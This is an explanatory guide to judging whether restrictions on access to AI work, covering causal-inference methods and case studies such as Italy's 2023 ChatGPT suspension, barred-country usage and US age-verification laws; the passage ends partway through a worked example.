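# How to Tell Whether a Restriction on Access to AI Worked

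## What it means for a restriction to work, and how to tell

A restriction on access to AI is a law, an official order or a company decision that bars some people, places or uses from an AI system. Governments adopt restrictions to protect children, for instance, or to stop a particular kind of abuse, and companies adopt them to keep powerful tools away from attackers. Judging whether a restriction worked requires defining "worked" clearly and estimating what would have happened without the restriction, but people who argue publicly about these rules often do neither.

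### Four kinds of restriction

Scribner (2026) points out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that US states can already limit who may use AI, what it can do and where people can use it. Other governments and AI companies impose much the same kinds of restrictions.

A national block shuts a whole country out of a service. Either the country's own government or the company can impose it. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, does not offer Claude in Russia. In mid-November 2026 it tightened the rule to bar employees of companies registered in Russia from using Claude even while they are abroad, according to Charter'97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a Belarusian news site.

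A bar on minors limits what people under a certain age can access. New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that, from 1 January 2027, companion chatbots may not show a dozen "unsafe" features to anyone under 18. The law restricts only certain functions, so teenagers may still use chatbots.

Other rules ban a function for everybody. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) states that since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, along with child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such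 material.

Finally, a company can release a system only to users it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's vetting scheme for security professionals has had three tiers of access since October, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). At the end of November it opened to US public-sector security teams working in Amazon's government cloud, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

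### The chain from rule to harm

All of these restrictions are supposed to reduce some harm, and they can only do so through a chain of steps. It helps to ask about each step separately.

| Link | The restriction succeeds at this link if | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | the law, order or company policy is in force | legal texts, terms of service |
| Compliance | services do what the rule requires of them | test visits, audits |
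| Access | the people it targets cannot reach the service or function | attempts by test users, the number of resellers |
| Use | those people use it less than they otherwise would have | surveys, traffic data |
| Harm | the damage that prompted the rule is smaller than it otherwise would have been | police and health records, complaints |

Four things commonly go wrong. Non-compliance means a service doesn't do what the restriction requires, either because it refuses outright or because it runs a check that stops nobody. Circumvention means users reach the restricted service anyway, for example by misstating their age or by using a VPN (virtual private network), software that makes them appear to be in another place. Substitution means users switch to another service that does the same job. Reporting bias means people start to detect or report more or less harm, and observers mistake that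 for a change in how much harm occurs.

Anthropic's block on Russia shows how a restriction can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Anthropic both wrote the rule and runs the service, so compliance should be about as good as it gets, and the little evidence available suggests that it is. Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian firm MWS AI, told the news agency TASS that up to 90% of Russian Claude users may have run into restrictions after the November change. Some lost their accounts. Others had to verify their identity, and fewer than 5% of those who sent in documents succeeded, Charter'97 reported.

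The 90% is an upper figure, which the firm derived from market participants, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers. The claim also became stronger as news outlets repeated it. Kopylov spoke of users who "may have encountered restrictions", a group that includes people whom Anthropic only asked for documents. The headline of *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet ComNews, described them as account holders who may have lost access. Charter'97 went furthest, reporting in its headline that nearly 90% of Russians lacked artificial intelligence altogether.

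There is decent evidence that blocking official access to foreign AI services in Russia did not end access. Resellers of these services barely existed there at the end of 2025, but by August 2026 there were about 50, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026), which drew on the newspaper Vedomosti. GPTunneL, a large Russian aggregator of AI services, estimated this grey market's turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, compared with 700 million for legal suppliers. GPTunneL has a stake in the market, and its estimate covers foreign AI services generally. The estimate also predates the November tightening, which may have closed some of these routes.

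There is much less evidence about the last two links. A reseller's turnover gives some indication of how much people use the blocked services, but not of how much they would have used them without the block. The specialists cited by ComNews expect Russian interest in Chinese models to grow, which would be substitution, but so far that is a forecast. None of these figures measures harm. Someone who says the block "worked" without naming a link could therefore be right about compliance, half right about access and guessing about the rest, so the claim has no definite meaning.

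The chain can also break earlier. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites, which undress people in uploaded photos, still opened in Germany and Italy on the day the EU ban took effect (Mantzarlis 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). This alone does not prove non-compliance, because a provider with adequate safeguards may stay on the market. So the two reporters uploaded a photorealistic image to ten sites. None rejected it on content grounds, and six produced a nude for free. But the reporters had used an AI-generated person to avoid undressing a real one, and the law protects identifiable people, so this test does not prove non-compliance either. The safeguards look very weak, since the sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. Mantzarlis suggests that to settle whether the sites comply, regulators would need to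 see how they process uploads, or set up a legal way to test them with donated photos of real people.

### Costs to people outside the target

A restriction can succeed at every step and still not be worthwhile, because it also burdens people it was never aimed at. Age rules are the clearest example. The New York law forbids the listed features for minors and for any user whose age the company has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill's text. Adults must therefore have their age checked or go without the features. An AFP report published by The Express Tribune, *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), describes the law as requiring age verification. On the wording that Bot Mutiny reports, a company could apparently also comply by leaving ages unchecked and switching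 the features off for everyone, in which case all adult users would lose them.

Vetted release has a similar problem with false alarms. When Anthropic put the first public Fable model on sale in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. The company acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because that figure includes justified triggers, it is an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted by mistake. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist or a security engineer presumably met the safeguards far more often than a novelist did.

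Restrictions also prevent useful work, a less visible harm. Anthropic says some of the organisations in its early limited-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Nobody knows how many they would have found with other tools, but defenders outside the programme did not have the same access.

### The counterfactual

To tell whether a restriction worked, compare what happened with what would have happened over the same period without it. This second outcome, the counterfactual, can't be observed, so it has to be estimated. Most claims that a restriction worked rest on a before-and-after comparison instead. For example, if use was 40% before a rule and 30% after it, the ten-point drop is attributed to the rule. This assumes that use would have stayed at 40% without the rule, which is usually a poor estimate.

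The outcome a restriction targets can change for other reasons, such as a rival product launching, school holidays starting or a novelty wearing off. Legislators also tend to act when alarm is at its height, and whatever caused the alarm may have been about to subside anyway, so a restriction can appear to have caused a decline that would have happened without it. A restriction can also look less effective than it was, which matters for AI because the number of users has been growing so fast. If use of a chatbot rises from 20% to 25% after a restriction but would otherwise have reached 35%, the restriction can look like a failure even though it kept use ten points lower.

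### Difference-in-differences

The commonest remedy is to find a comparison group, people or places not subject to the restriction, and see how much things changed there. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the restricted group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period. With invented numbers for the share of teenagers who use some service every week:

| | Before | After | Change |
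|---|---|---|---|
| Where the restriction applies | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Elsewhere | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

Use fell from 40% to 30% in the restricted place and from 40% to 35% in the comparison places. If the restricted place had followed the others, its use would have fallen only to 35%. The estimated effect of the restriction is therefore (30 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −10 + 5 = −5 points, half the before-and-after drop.

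This estimate depends on an assumption economists call parallel trends, which is that use in both groups would have changed in the same way without the restriction. The groups need not start at the same level. If the comparison group had gone from 60% to 55%, the estimate would be the same. But when the levels differ, "the same way" could mean by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. Suppose the comparison group fell from 20% to 15% while the restricted group fell from 40% to 30%. In percentage points, the comparison group fell by five and the restricted group by ten, so the estimated effect is still five points. In proportion, both groups lost a quarter of their users, so the estimated effect is zero. The data can't show which measure is right, so the analyst has to argue for one, preferably before seeing the results.

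The assumption concerns a counterfactual, so no one can test it directly, as *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) stresses. Researchers can, however, look at earlier data. If the two groups moved together for years before the rule, it is more believable that they would have continued to do so without it. Suppose the same survey had run a year before the "before" figures and found 46% in the restricted place and 42% elsewhere. Over that year, with no restriction anywhere, use fell by six points in the restricted place and two elsewhere, a difference of four points. If that difference continued the following year, it accounts for four of the five points, and the restriction accounts for one.

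This check has become standard practice, both by eye and with statistical tests, according to the survey *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022). It is much better at casting doubt on a result than at confirming one, because a test that finds no earlier divergence may have had too little data to detect it. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter test, which requires evidence that any earlier difference in trends was negligible. It applies this test to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on policing and crime, and finds that the effects in that study may be only differences in trend that the usual checks could not detect.

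Even convincing earlier data describe only the past, so drawing conclusions about the period after the rule requires a further assumption. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) states one: if the earlier divergence stayed below a limit the analyst fixed in advance, the later divergence was no worse than the earlier one. Whether that is plausible depends on the case. Ten years of matching trends are little help if the comparison country launched its own school campaign against chatbots in the month the restriction began. So the analyst also needs a substantive reason to think the groups are comparable, and must know what else happened in both places.

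The restriction must also not affect the comparison group, because any spillover biases the estimate. VPNs can cause this problem. If a researcher counts users by apparent location, a teenager who switches on a VPN disappears from the restricted country's count and may be added to the comparison country's. Use then seems to fall in one country and rise in the other, so the estimated effect is large even though nobody has stopped using AI. Rules that begin at different dates in different places also need care, because the usual regression can blend effects from different dates.

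### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison, typically when a whole country adopts a restriction and its neighbours all differ from it in some way. In synthetic control, the researcher instead compares the country with a weighted mix of unrestricted places, choosing the mix that best reproduces the country's figures over the whole period before the rule. Suppose the country stood at 40% just before the rule. A mix of three-quarters country A (44%) and one-quarter country B (28%) also gives 40%, and it matches the country's figure in each earlier year too. After the rule, A falls to 40% and B to 20%, so the mix falls to 35%. If the restricted country is then at 30%, the estimated effect is again five points.

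To judge whether a gap of that size is meaningful, the researcher can run the same procedure on each unrestricted country as if it had adopted the rule. If several of them also show five-point gaps, the method is picking up ordinary noise. This approach needs a long run of earlier figures, because almost any country can be matched at one or two dates by luck. Those figures do not exist for a chatbot that a government blocked within a few months of its release.

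## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, and the countries where it was never offered

Researchers can rarely observe the same place with and without a restriction in quick succession, but they nearly could in Italy in spring 2023. ChatGPT was available there in March, unavailable for most of April, and available again at the end of the month, while other Western European countries kept it throughout. Three teams of researchers have studied those four weeks, and they disagree about what happened. OpenAI, ChatGPT's US developer, has refused for years to serve countries such as China and Russia, but it never offered ChatGPT there, so researchers have no earlier period of access to compare.

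### What the Italian authority ordered

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, an English text of the announcement from the German legal publisher Otto Schmidt, gives four reasons. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected. It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. And because OpenAI did not check ages, children could receive unsuitable answers.

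The order restricted OpenAI's use of data but did not forbid anyone to use a chatbot. Because ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded, and offered to cooperate.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and then asked it in writing to lift the order. The Garante's decision, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training. It had to let people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and have errors about themselves corrected or erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to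 ask Italian users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18. The two conditions with later deadlines were a public information campaign and a plan for proper age verification to start by 30 September. Service returned on 28 April (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023).

### Whether it worked on the authority's own terms

The Garante wanted OpenAI to handle personal data lawfully, so the most relevant evidence is whether OpenAI complied, and by that measure the suspension looks fairly successful. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI introduced an online opt-out form, a longer privacy policy that people could read before signing up, and a "welcome back" page for Italian users with links to the new information. The Garante had set a list of requirements and a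 deadline, and OpenAI met the requirements within 17 days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Some of these changes might have come without Italy's order. *A cautionary tale* (2023), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that regulators in France, Germany and Spain were also discussing whether AI complied with EU privacy law. Comparing Italy with those countries, the usual way to check, fails here because OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. French users got much the same improvements without a French order. A difference-in-differences estimate of the order's effect on privacy would therefore be near zero even if the order had caused all the improvements.

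There is less evidence of effects beyond compliance. The age check that OpenAI had to install by 30 April relied on the age users typed in, so OpenAI could fully meet that condition while children kept using ChatGPT.

Courts have not settled the legal question either. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), the court based its ruling almost entirely on a procedural point.

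Economists studied what Italians lost during the same four weeks, while the service was off. Their findings help little in judging whether the suspension achieved its aim, though people easily confuse the two questions. One of the papers below concludes that such bans are "often ineffective" because users can get around them with VPNs. That would be a serious objection if the Garante had wanted to keep Italians away from chatbots, but Italians using VPNs did little to weaken the pressure on OpenAI, which still could not serve Italy openly until it met the conditions.

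### Three studies of programmers

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Its public projects have time-stamped records of who did what, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can follow people's work day by day. Kreitmeir and Raschky used these records in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in force. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample and different conclusions. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers for four months. All three papers use difference-in-differences.

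| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 (1,786 Italian) | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Window | 2 working days before and after, then 3 more days | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main measure | whether a user published a software release that day | whether a user did any productive work that day | number of code changes, proposed changes and new projects per week |
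| Effect of the block overall | about −50%, only for users listing an organisation and only for 2 days | no clear effect | −6.4% |
| Effect on newer accounts | no clear effect | about +8 to 9% | −15.2% |

The 50% fall in releases is the most striking result and the least reliable. On a typical day, 2.4% of the users who listed a company or other organisation published a release, which is a finished version of a program that others can download. In the first two working days of the block, the estimated chance for Italians fell by 1.2 percentage points, half of that 2.4%. About 960 Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so roughly 23 of them would have published a release on an ordinary day, and the estimated fall amounts to about a dozen fewer a day for two days. Because these numbers are small, the margin of error is wide, from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths.

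The paper's other results give this finding little support. Total activity did not fall, and two broader measures of output fell by amounts that could easily be chance. The paper found no effect on any measure for users who listed no organisation. Of the sixteen estimates of the block's effect in the main analysis, only this one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and about one would be expected to pass by chance even if the block had done nothing.

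A 50% fall is also implausibly large. Average output could have halved only if at least half of all releases depended on ChatGPT, which was four months old and which many programmers had presumably not adopted. GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool for writing code, kept working in Italy throughout. The abstract describes the result as a 50% fall in "the output of Italian developers", which is much broader than the one measure that changed.

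In 2024, with four times as many users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in overall output. Their main results no longer report releases separately. But they found that Italians became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks on a project. More surprisingly, Italians with newer accounts, created in 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

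The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and that beginners lost time on mistakes they could not spot. The paper cites an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The paper acknowledges that its data would look the same if ChatGPT had only been a distraction. It also tests many outcomes, which raises the odds of a chance finding. After correction for this, the evidence for a rise in accepted changes remains strong, but the evidence for higher output becomes borderline.

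Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. The quarter of users with the newest accounts produced 15.2% less during the block, while more experienced users showed no clear change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though that estimate is weak. Bonabi and colleagues describe their main result as a 6.4% productivity gain from access to ChatGPT, but they observed a 6.4% fall after people lost it. The two effects may differ, because someone who has arranged their work around a tool may lose more when it disappears than they gained when it arrived, at least for a few weeks.

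The 6.4% estimate also depends on which earlier weeks count as normal. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was 6 to 7% higher seven and eight weeks before the block than in the last week before it, and roughly level over the final month. None of these earlier differences is statistically significant, so the study passes the usual check for parallel trends. But averaging the paper's weekly figures puts output during the block about 6.4% below the average of all eight earlier weeks, and only about 4% below the average of the last four.

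The fall was also uneven. Output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first-week fall is clearly distinguishable from zero. The fourth week included Italy's public holiday on 25 April, a Tuesday in 2023. The model adjusts for the number of working days but can't adjust for people who also took the Monday off.

### Why the results conflict

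Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the study period, arguing that software takes weeks to write and test, so a study covering four days on each side will miss most of the effect. That is a reasonable concern in general, but it doesn't fit their own results. Their biggest fall came in the first week, measured against the week just before, and Kreitmeir and Raschky compared almost exactly the same days in 2024 without finding a fall.

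The measure of output is a better candidate. The 2024 study records whether a programmer did any productive work on a given day. Someone who drops from their usual ten code changes a day to six counts as equally productive, while a weekly count of changes would show a 40% fall. So ChatGPT might have affected how much people did without affecting whether they worked. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their findings broadly hold when they use counts instead.

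The choice of users differs too. One study defines "less experienced" accounts as those opened in 2017 or later, about half the sample, while the other uses the newest quarter. Account age is only a proxy for experience, since a veteran programmer can open a GitHub account late. If ChatGPT helped complete novices but hindered people with a few years' practice, the two results could both be right. Neither study tests this, and it would be odd for the effect to change sign so neatly. The choice of comparison countries seems to matter less, at least in the 2024 paper, where dropping any one of the three made little difference.

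Substitution and circumvention complicate all of these estimates, and the papers contradict each other about both. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Italians could still use two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Bonabi and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, well after the block.

GitHub Copilot was certainly available. To see whether programmers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They regard these drops as similar and conclude that few people switched. But switching would also make output fall less in the first group, and the margins of error are too wide to rule it out.

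The 2023 paper used synthetic control to compare circumvention in Italy with that in the other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on 3 April, the first working day of the block, and then faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% that week. Searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one, and the later part of this reference on the United Kingdom's age checks explains how to read such figures. To test whether VPNs distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues look only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. But the rush to VPNs seems to have come on the first working day, so their check probably doesn't exclude much circumvention.

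The estimates are pulled towards zero because they count everyone in Italy as blocked, including people who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN and people who had never used it. The measured average effect is roughly the effect on people who really lost access, multiplied by their share of the sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of them got around the block. Then only 15% lost access, and an average fall in output of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 43% among them. If hardly anyone had a VPN, the same average would mean a fall of about 21%. Without knowing who used ChatGPT, nobody can work out from these studies how much it helps a person who uses it. The studies do estimate the effect of this block on output, workarounds included, which a government weighing a similar block would want to know. The most defensible figure is a fall of a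 few per cent in programmers' output, mostly in the first week. Whether beginners did better or worse is unresolved.

### Share prices and financial analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used the stock market to estimate what investors thought the block would cost, based on firms' exposure to generative AI. Italian firms with more exposure underperformed by about 8.7% during the block, according to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, which describes a comparison with matched European firms.

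Four weeks without ChatGPT can't explain a fall that large. If a company is worth fifteen times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks, about a thirteenth of a year, would reduce its value by about half a per cent. So if the estimate is right, investors must have expected something worse, such as a lengthy ban or a hostile climate for AI in Italy. Other news may also have hurt those firms in April 2023. If investors did expect a lengthy ban, they were wrong, since the service came back within the month.

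The part of the study about financial analysts is more persuasive. During the block, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm. Any news about the firm would have reached both groups, so the comparison rules out many other explanations for the difference. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, most for firms that few analysts and foreign investors followed, which suggests that investors had less information.

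Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues added evidence about AI use in a later version of their paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They ran text detectors on analysts' writing and found that signs of AI fell among the domestic analysts while the block lasted. This is direct evidence that one profession used ChatGPT less, whereas the GitHub studies rested on the assumption that programmers did. The evidence is only as reliable as the detectors.

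### Countries that OpenAI does not serve

Researchers also rely mainly on text detectors to study places where ChatGPT has never been available. OpenAI bars users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In the early versions, people needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China adds its own restrictions.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them. Preprints are useful for this because they are public, appear quickly and come from all over the world. The team collected abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and asked ChatGPT to polish them, using a variety of instructions. They then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell the original abstracts from the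 polished ones, and ran it on more recent abstracts.

The classifier relies on word choice. Early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and avoided some that scientists commonly use. One such word doesn't prove that an abstract was written with AI, but the pattern is visible across many thousands of abstracts. The classifier was tested on abstracts it had not seen and on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI. It was more accurate than two commercial detectors, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, which missed a lot of the polished text.

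The results were the opposite of what a successful restriction would produce. By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, papers whose authors were all in barred countries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be flagged in the biomedical sample, and 2.2 points more likely in a sample dominated by physics, mathematics and computer science. The difference appeared before the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, so that chatbot probably does not explain it.

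The authors conclude that the restriction has been ineffective in science. They have good evidence that it failed to prevent use, but it is much harder to say whether it reduced use, because there is no earlier period without the restriction for comparison. In Italy, researchers could compare what programmers did with ChatGPT and then without it. Chinese scientists never had legal access, so the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show only how often the classifier detects ChatGPT use by mistake.

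Countries also differ in how much their scientists want the tool. Scientists who must publish in English as a second language gain more from a program that polishes their writing, so China's 22% could be double the level elsewhere and still be well below what it would have been without the restriction.

Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in the barred countries, by 2.2 points over the full period. This helps somewhat, but South Korea and China differ in more than their access to ChatGPT, including in how universities reward publication and in what other writing help scientists can buy. More than 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, so the study is largely a comparison between one country and the rest. The sample of tens of thousands of papers makes the estimates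 look precise, but it can't separate the effect of the bar from everything else that is distinctive about China. Preprints from the other barred countries also showed more signs of ChatGPT than those from countries with access, though fewer than Chinese ones, which is some evidence against a purely Chinese explanation.

The study also analyses a "clean" period from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. It found no significant difference between barred and permitted countries, and treats that as evidence against a large effect of the bar. This is very weak evidence, because there was almost no ChatGPT use to detect yet. Judging by the regression figures, the classifier flagged about 3% of biomedical abstracts in those ten weeks, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed. Real use was therefore around one abstract in a hundred.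 The margin of error on the difference between countries was nearly two percentage points either way, so the bar could have stopped nearly all early use without producing a detectable difference.

A classifier's raw count includes false alarms as well as true hits, but false alarms can't explain the difference between barred countries and the others. Before ChatGPT's release, the false alarm rate in the biomedical sample was 2.35% for barred countries and 2.01% for the others, and in the physics and computing sample it was lower for barred countries. Missed cases could explain the difference if the classifier caught polished Chinese abstracts more often than polished abstracts from elsewhere.

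For the true share of polished abstracts to be the same in China and in permitted countries, the classifier would have to catch far fewer of them in permitted countries. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of unpolished abstracts everywhere and catches 90% of the polished ones from China. The 22.3% flagged in China then implies that ChatGPT had polished about 23% of abstracts there. For the share to be the same in permitted countries, where the classifier flagged 11.1%, it would have to catch only about 41% of polished abstracts. The researchers tested the classifier on abstracts from both groups of countries and found no difference nearly that large, although they made the test material themselves and real authors may give ChatGPT different instructions.

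A more serious limitation is that the classifier detects only the use of ChatGPT for writing. If Chinese scientists used it mainly to polish English while Americans used it to write code or summarise papers, the abstracts would show more use in China even if total use there were equal or lower. The paper acknowledges this. The classifier also can't identify who used ChatGPT on a text. A Chinese laboratory might have sent its draft to an editing service in a country where ChatGPT was legal, and the abstract would then show ChatGPT use even if the restriction had stopped the laboratory from using it.

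The method also quickly becomes less reliable. It depends on the word habits of one early model, and the signs of AI use change as companies release new models and writers learn to delete "delve". After Ernie Bot became widely available in China, a polished abstract was weaker evidence of ChatGPT use, so signs of AI use in later papers may reflect the use of a substitute.

The Italian and Chinese findings are compatible. A sudden block interrupts people's work for a few days or weeks because it catches them unprepared, while a bar that lasts for years gives others time to build businesses that help people evade it. Bao and colleagues describe sellers of ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers, much like the resellers who later appeared in Russia.

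### What a company's own count can show

The company that runs the service can see much more than an outside researcher with a classifier, because it has account details, payment records and connection logs. OpenAI stepped up its blocking on 9 July 2024 after it kept detecting traffic from China through its programming interface, which other software uses to reach its models. That traffic was direct evidence of use in a barred country, so OpenAI did not need to infer it from vocabulary.

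Yet a company's count includes only the people it catches. Users who hide their location well look like customers in Singapore or Japan. A company that tries harder to enforce its ban will also close more accounts, and so appear to have a bigger problem.

A company can estimate how many accounts it misses by using a technique biologists use to count animals they can't see. It needs two separate ways of detecting accounts. Suppose payment records reveal 1,000 accounts in a barred country, and patterns of language and working hours reveal 800, with 400 on both lists. Payment records caught half of the 800 accounts that the other method found. If they caught half of all the accounts, the total is about 2,000, of which 600 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, but someone careful enough to use a foreign bank card is probably careful about other clues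 as well. Such people tend to be missing from both lists, which makes the true total higher than 2,000.

Even an accurate total would measure only how many people use the service despite the restriction. To learn how many people the restriction keeps out, a company needs a date on which it changed, such as July 2024, when OpenAI tightened it. OpenAI could compare how many accounts became inactive that week in neighbouring countries and in places where few Chinese users would pretend to be. That would give a reasonable estimate of how many hidden users the new measures reached. OpenAI still would not know whether those people had stopped using AI, found a better way to hide their location or moved to a Chinese model.

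## Age checks on adult websites in 25 US states

Researchers studying ChatGPT in Italy and China had to guess how many people reached it through a VPN. The evidence is better for US state laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages, because a commercial research panel recorded what people did on their own computers and phones, even when they hid their location. Several states have since written age rules for companion chatbots, and people may respond to those in similar ways.

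### What the laws require and how the sites responded

Louisiana's law took effect on 1 January 2023. It covers websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic, which in practice leaves out social media. A covered site has to verify that each visitor is at least 18, for instance from a government ID, a payment card or a face scan, and ticking a box does not count. People can sue a site that fails to do this, and under a follow-up law from August 2023 the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $5,000 a day. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), the most detailed study of the laws' effects, reports that another 24 states had similar laws in force by the end of 2025 and that the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. State of Surveillance's privacy guide, *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State* (2026), gives a total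 of 27 states by late November 2026.

Pornhub, the most visited adult site in the world, now blocks everyone, including adults, in nearly all of these states. The exceptions are Louisiana, where it uses an outside age-checking service, and Ohio, where it argues that the law does not apply to it. Its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Brown and colleagues suggest that their owner, which is based in the Czech Republic, relied on the difficulty of enforcing a US state's law against a foreign firm. Pornhub's owner is also foreign, based in Canada, but Pornhub was more prominent and had already been through a scandal over child abuse material. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX.

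Pornhub blocked access from whole states, which the laws did not require. Most of the evidence therefore shows the effects of a leading site's withdrawal rather than the effects of asking adults for identification.

Estimates of non-compliance depend on whether every site counts equally or sites are weighted by viewing time. For *Papers, Please*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology loaded the million most popular websites from Texas and Georgia in August 2025 and looked for the software of 30 known age-checking companies. They found it on only 14.8% of self-described adult sites in Texas and 13.7% in Georgia. These are minimum figures, because the crawler could miss a check that appears only at login, and presumably also missed sites that block the state outright. But the percentages are so low mainly because the count gives an obscure site the same weight as Pornhub. About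 half of all viewing time before the laws was on sites that later complied.

### Following devices instead of locations

Comscore, a US company that measures online audiences, recruits volunteers to install a program that records which websites their device visits and for how long. Brown and colleagues used its records for 554,866 computers and phones from January 2022 to December 2024.

Google and most traffic-measurement services locate users by their internet address, which a VPN changes. Comscore instead assigns each device to its owner's home area, so a Texan who opens Pornhub through a server in Canada still appears in the data as a Texan on Pornhub. Comscore's panel does not record whether a VPN was running, so Brown and colleagues infer VPN use from the time that people in a blocked state kept spending on a site they should not have been able to reach.

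Some of Comscore's areas cross state lines, and Brown and colleagues assigned each of those to the state where most of its people live. Some apparent VPN use could therefore come from people who lived in an unrestricted state. This seems to be a small problem, because the results barely changed when they kept only the areas where more than 80% of the people live in one state.

### How a staggered rollout can mislead

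Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers can compare each newly restricted state with states that are still unrestricted. The United Kingdom introduced its age checks everywhere at once, which left no unrestricted region for comparison. But the usual way of combining the state comparisons can give a badly wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, people in each of two states would spend 100 hours on adult sites in every period if no law passed. The early state restricts access in period 2 and the late state in period 3. In the early state, the effect grows from 10 hours to 20.

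| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Late state | 100 | 100 | 90 |

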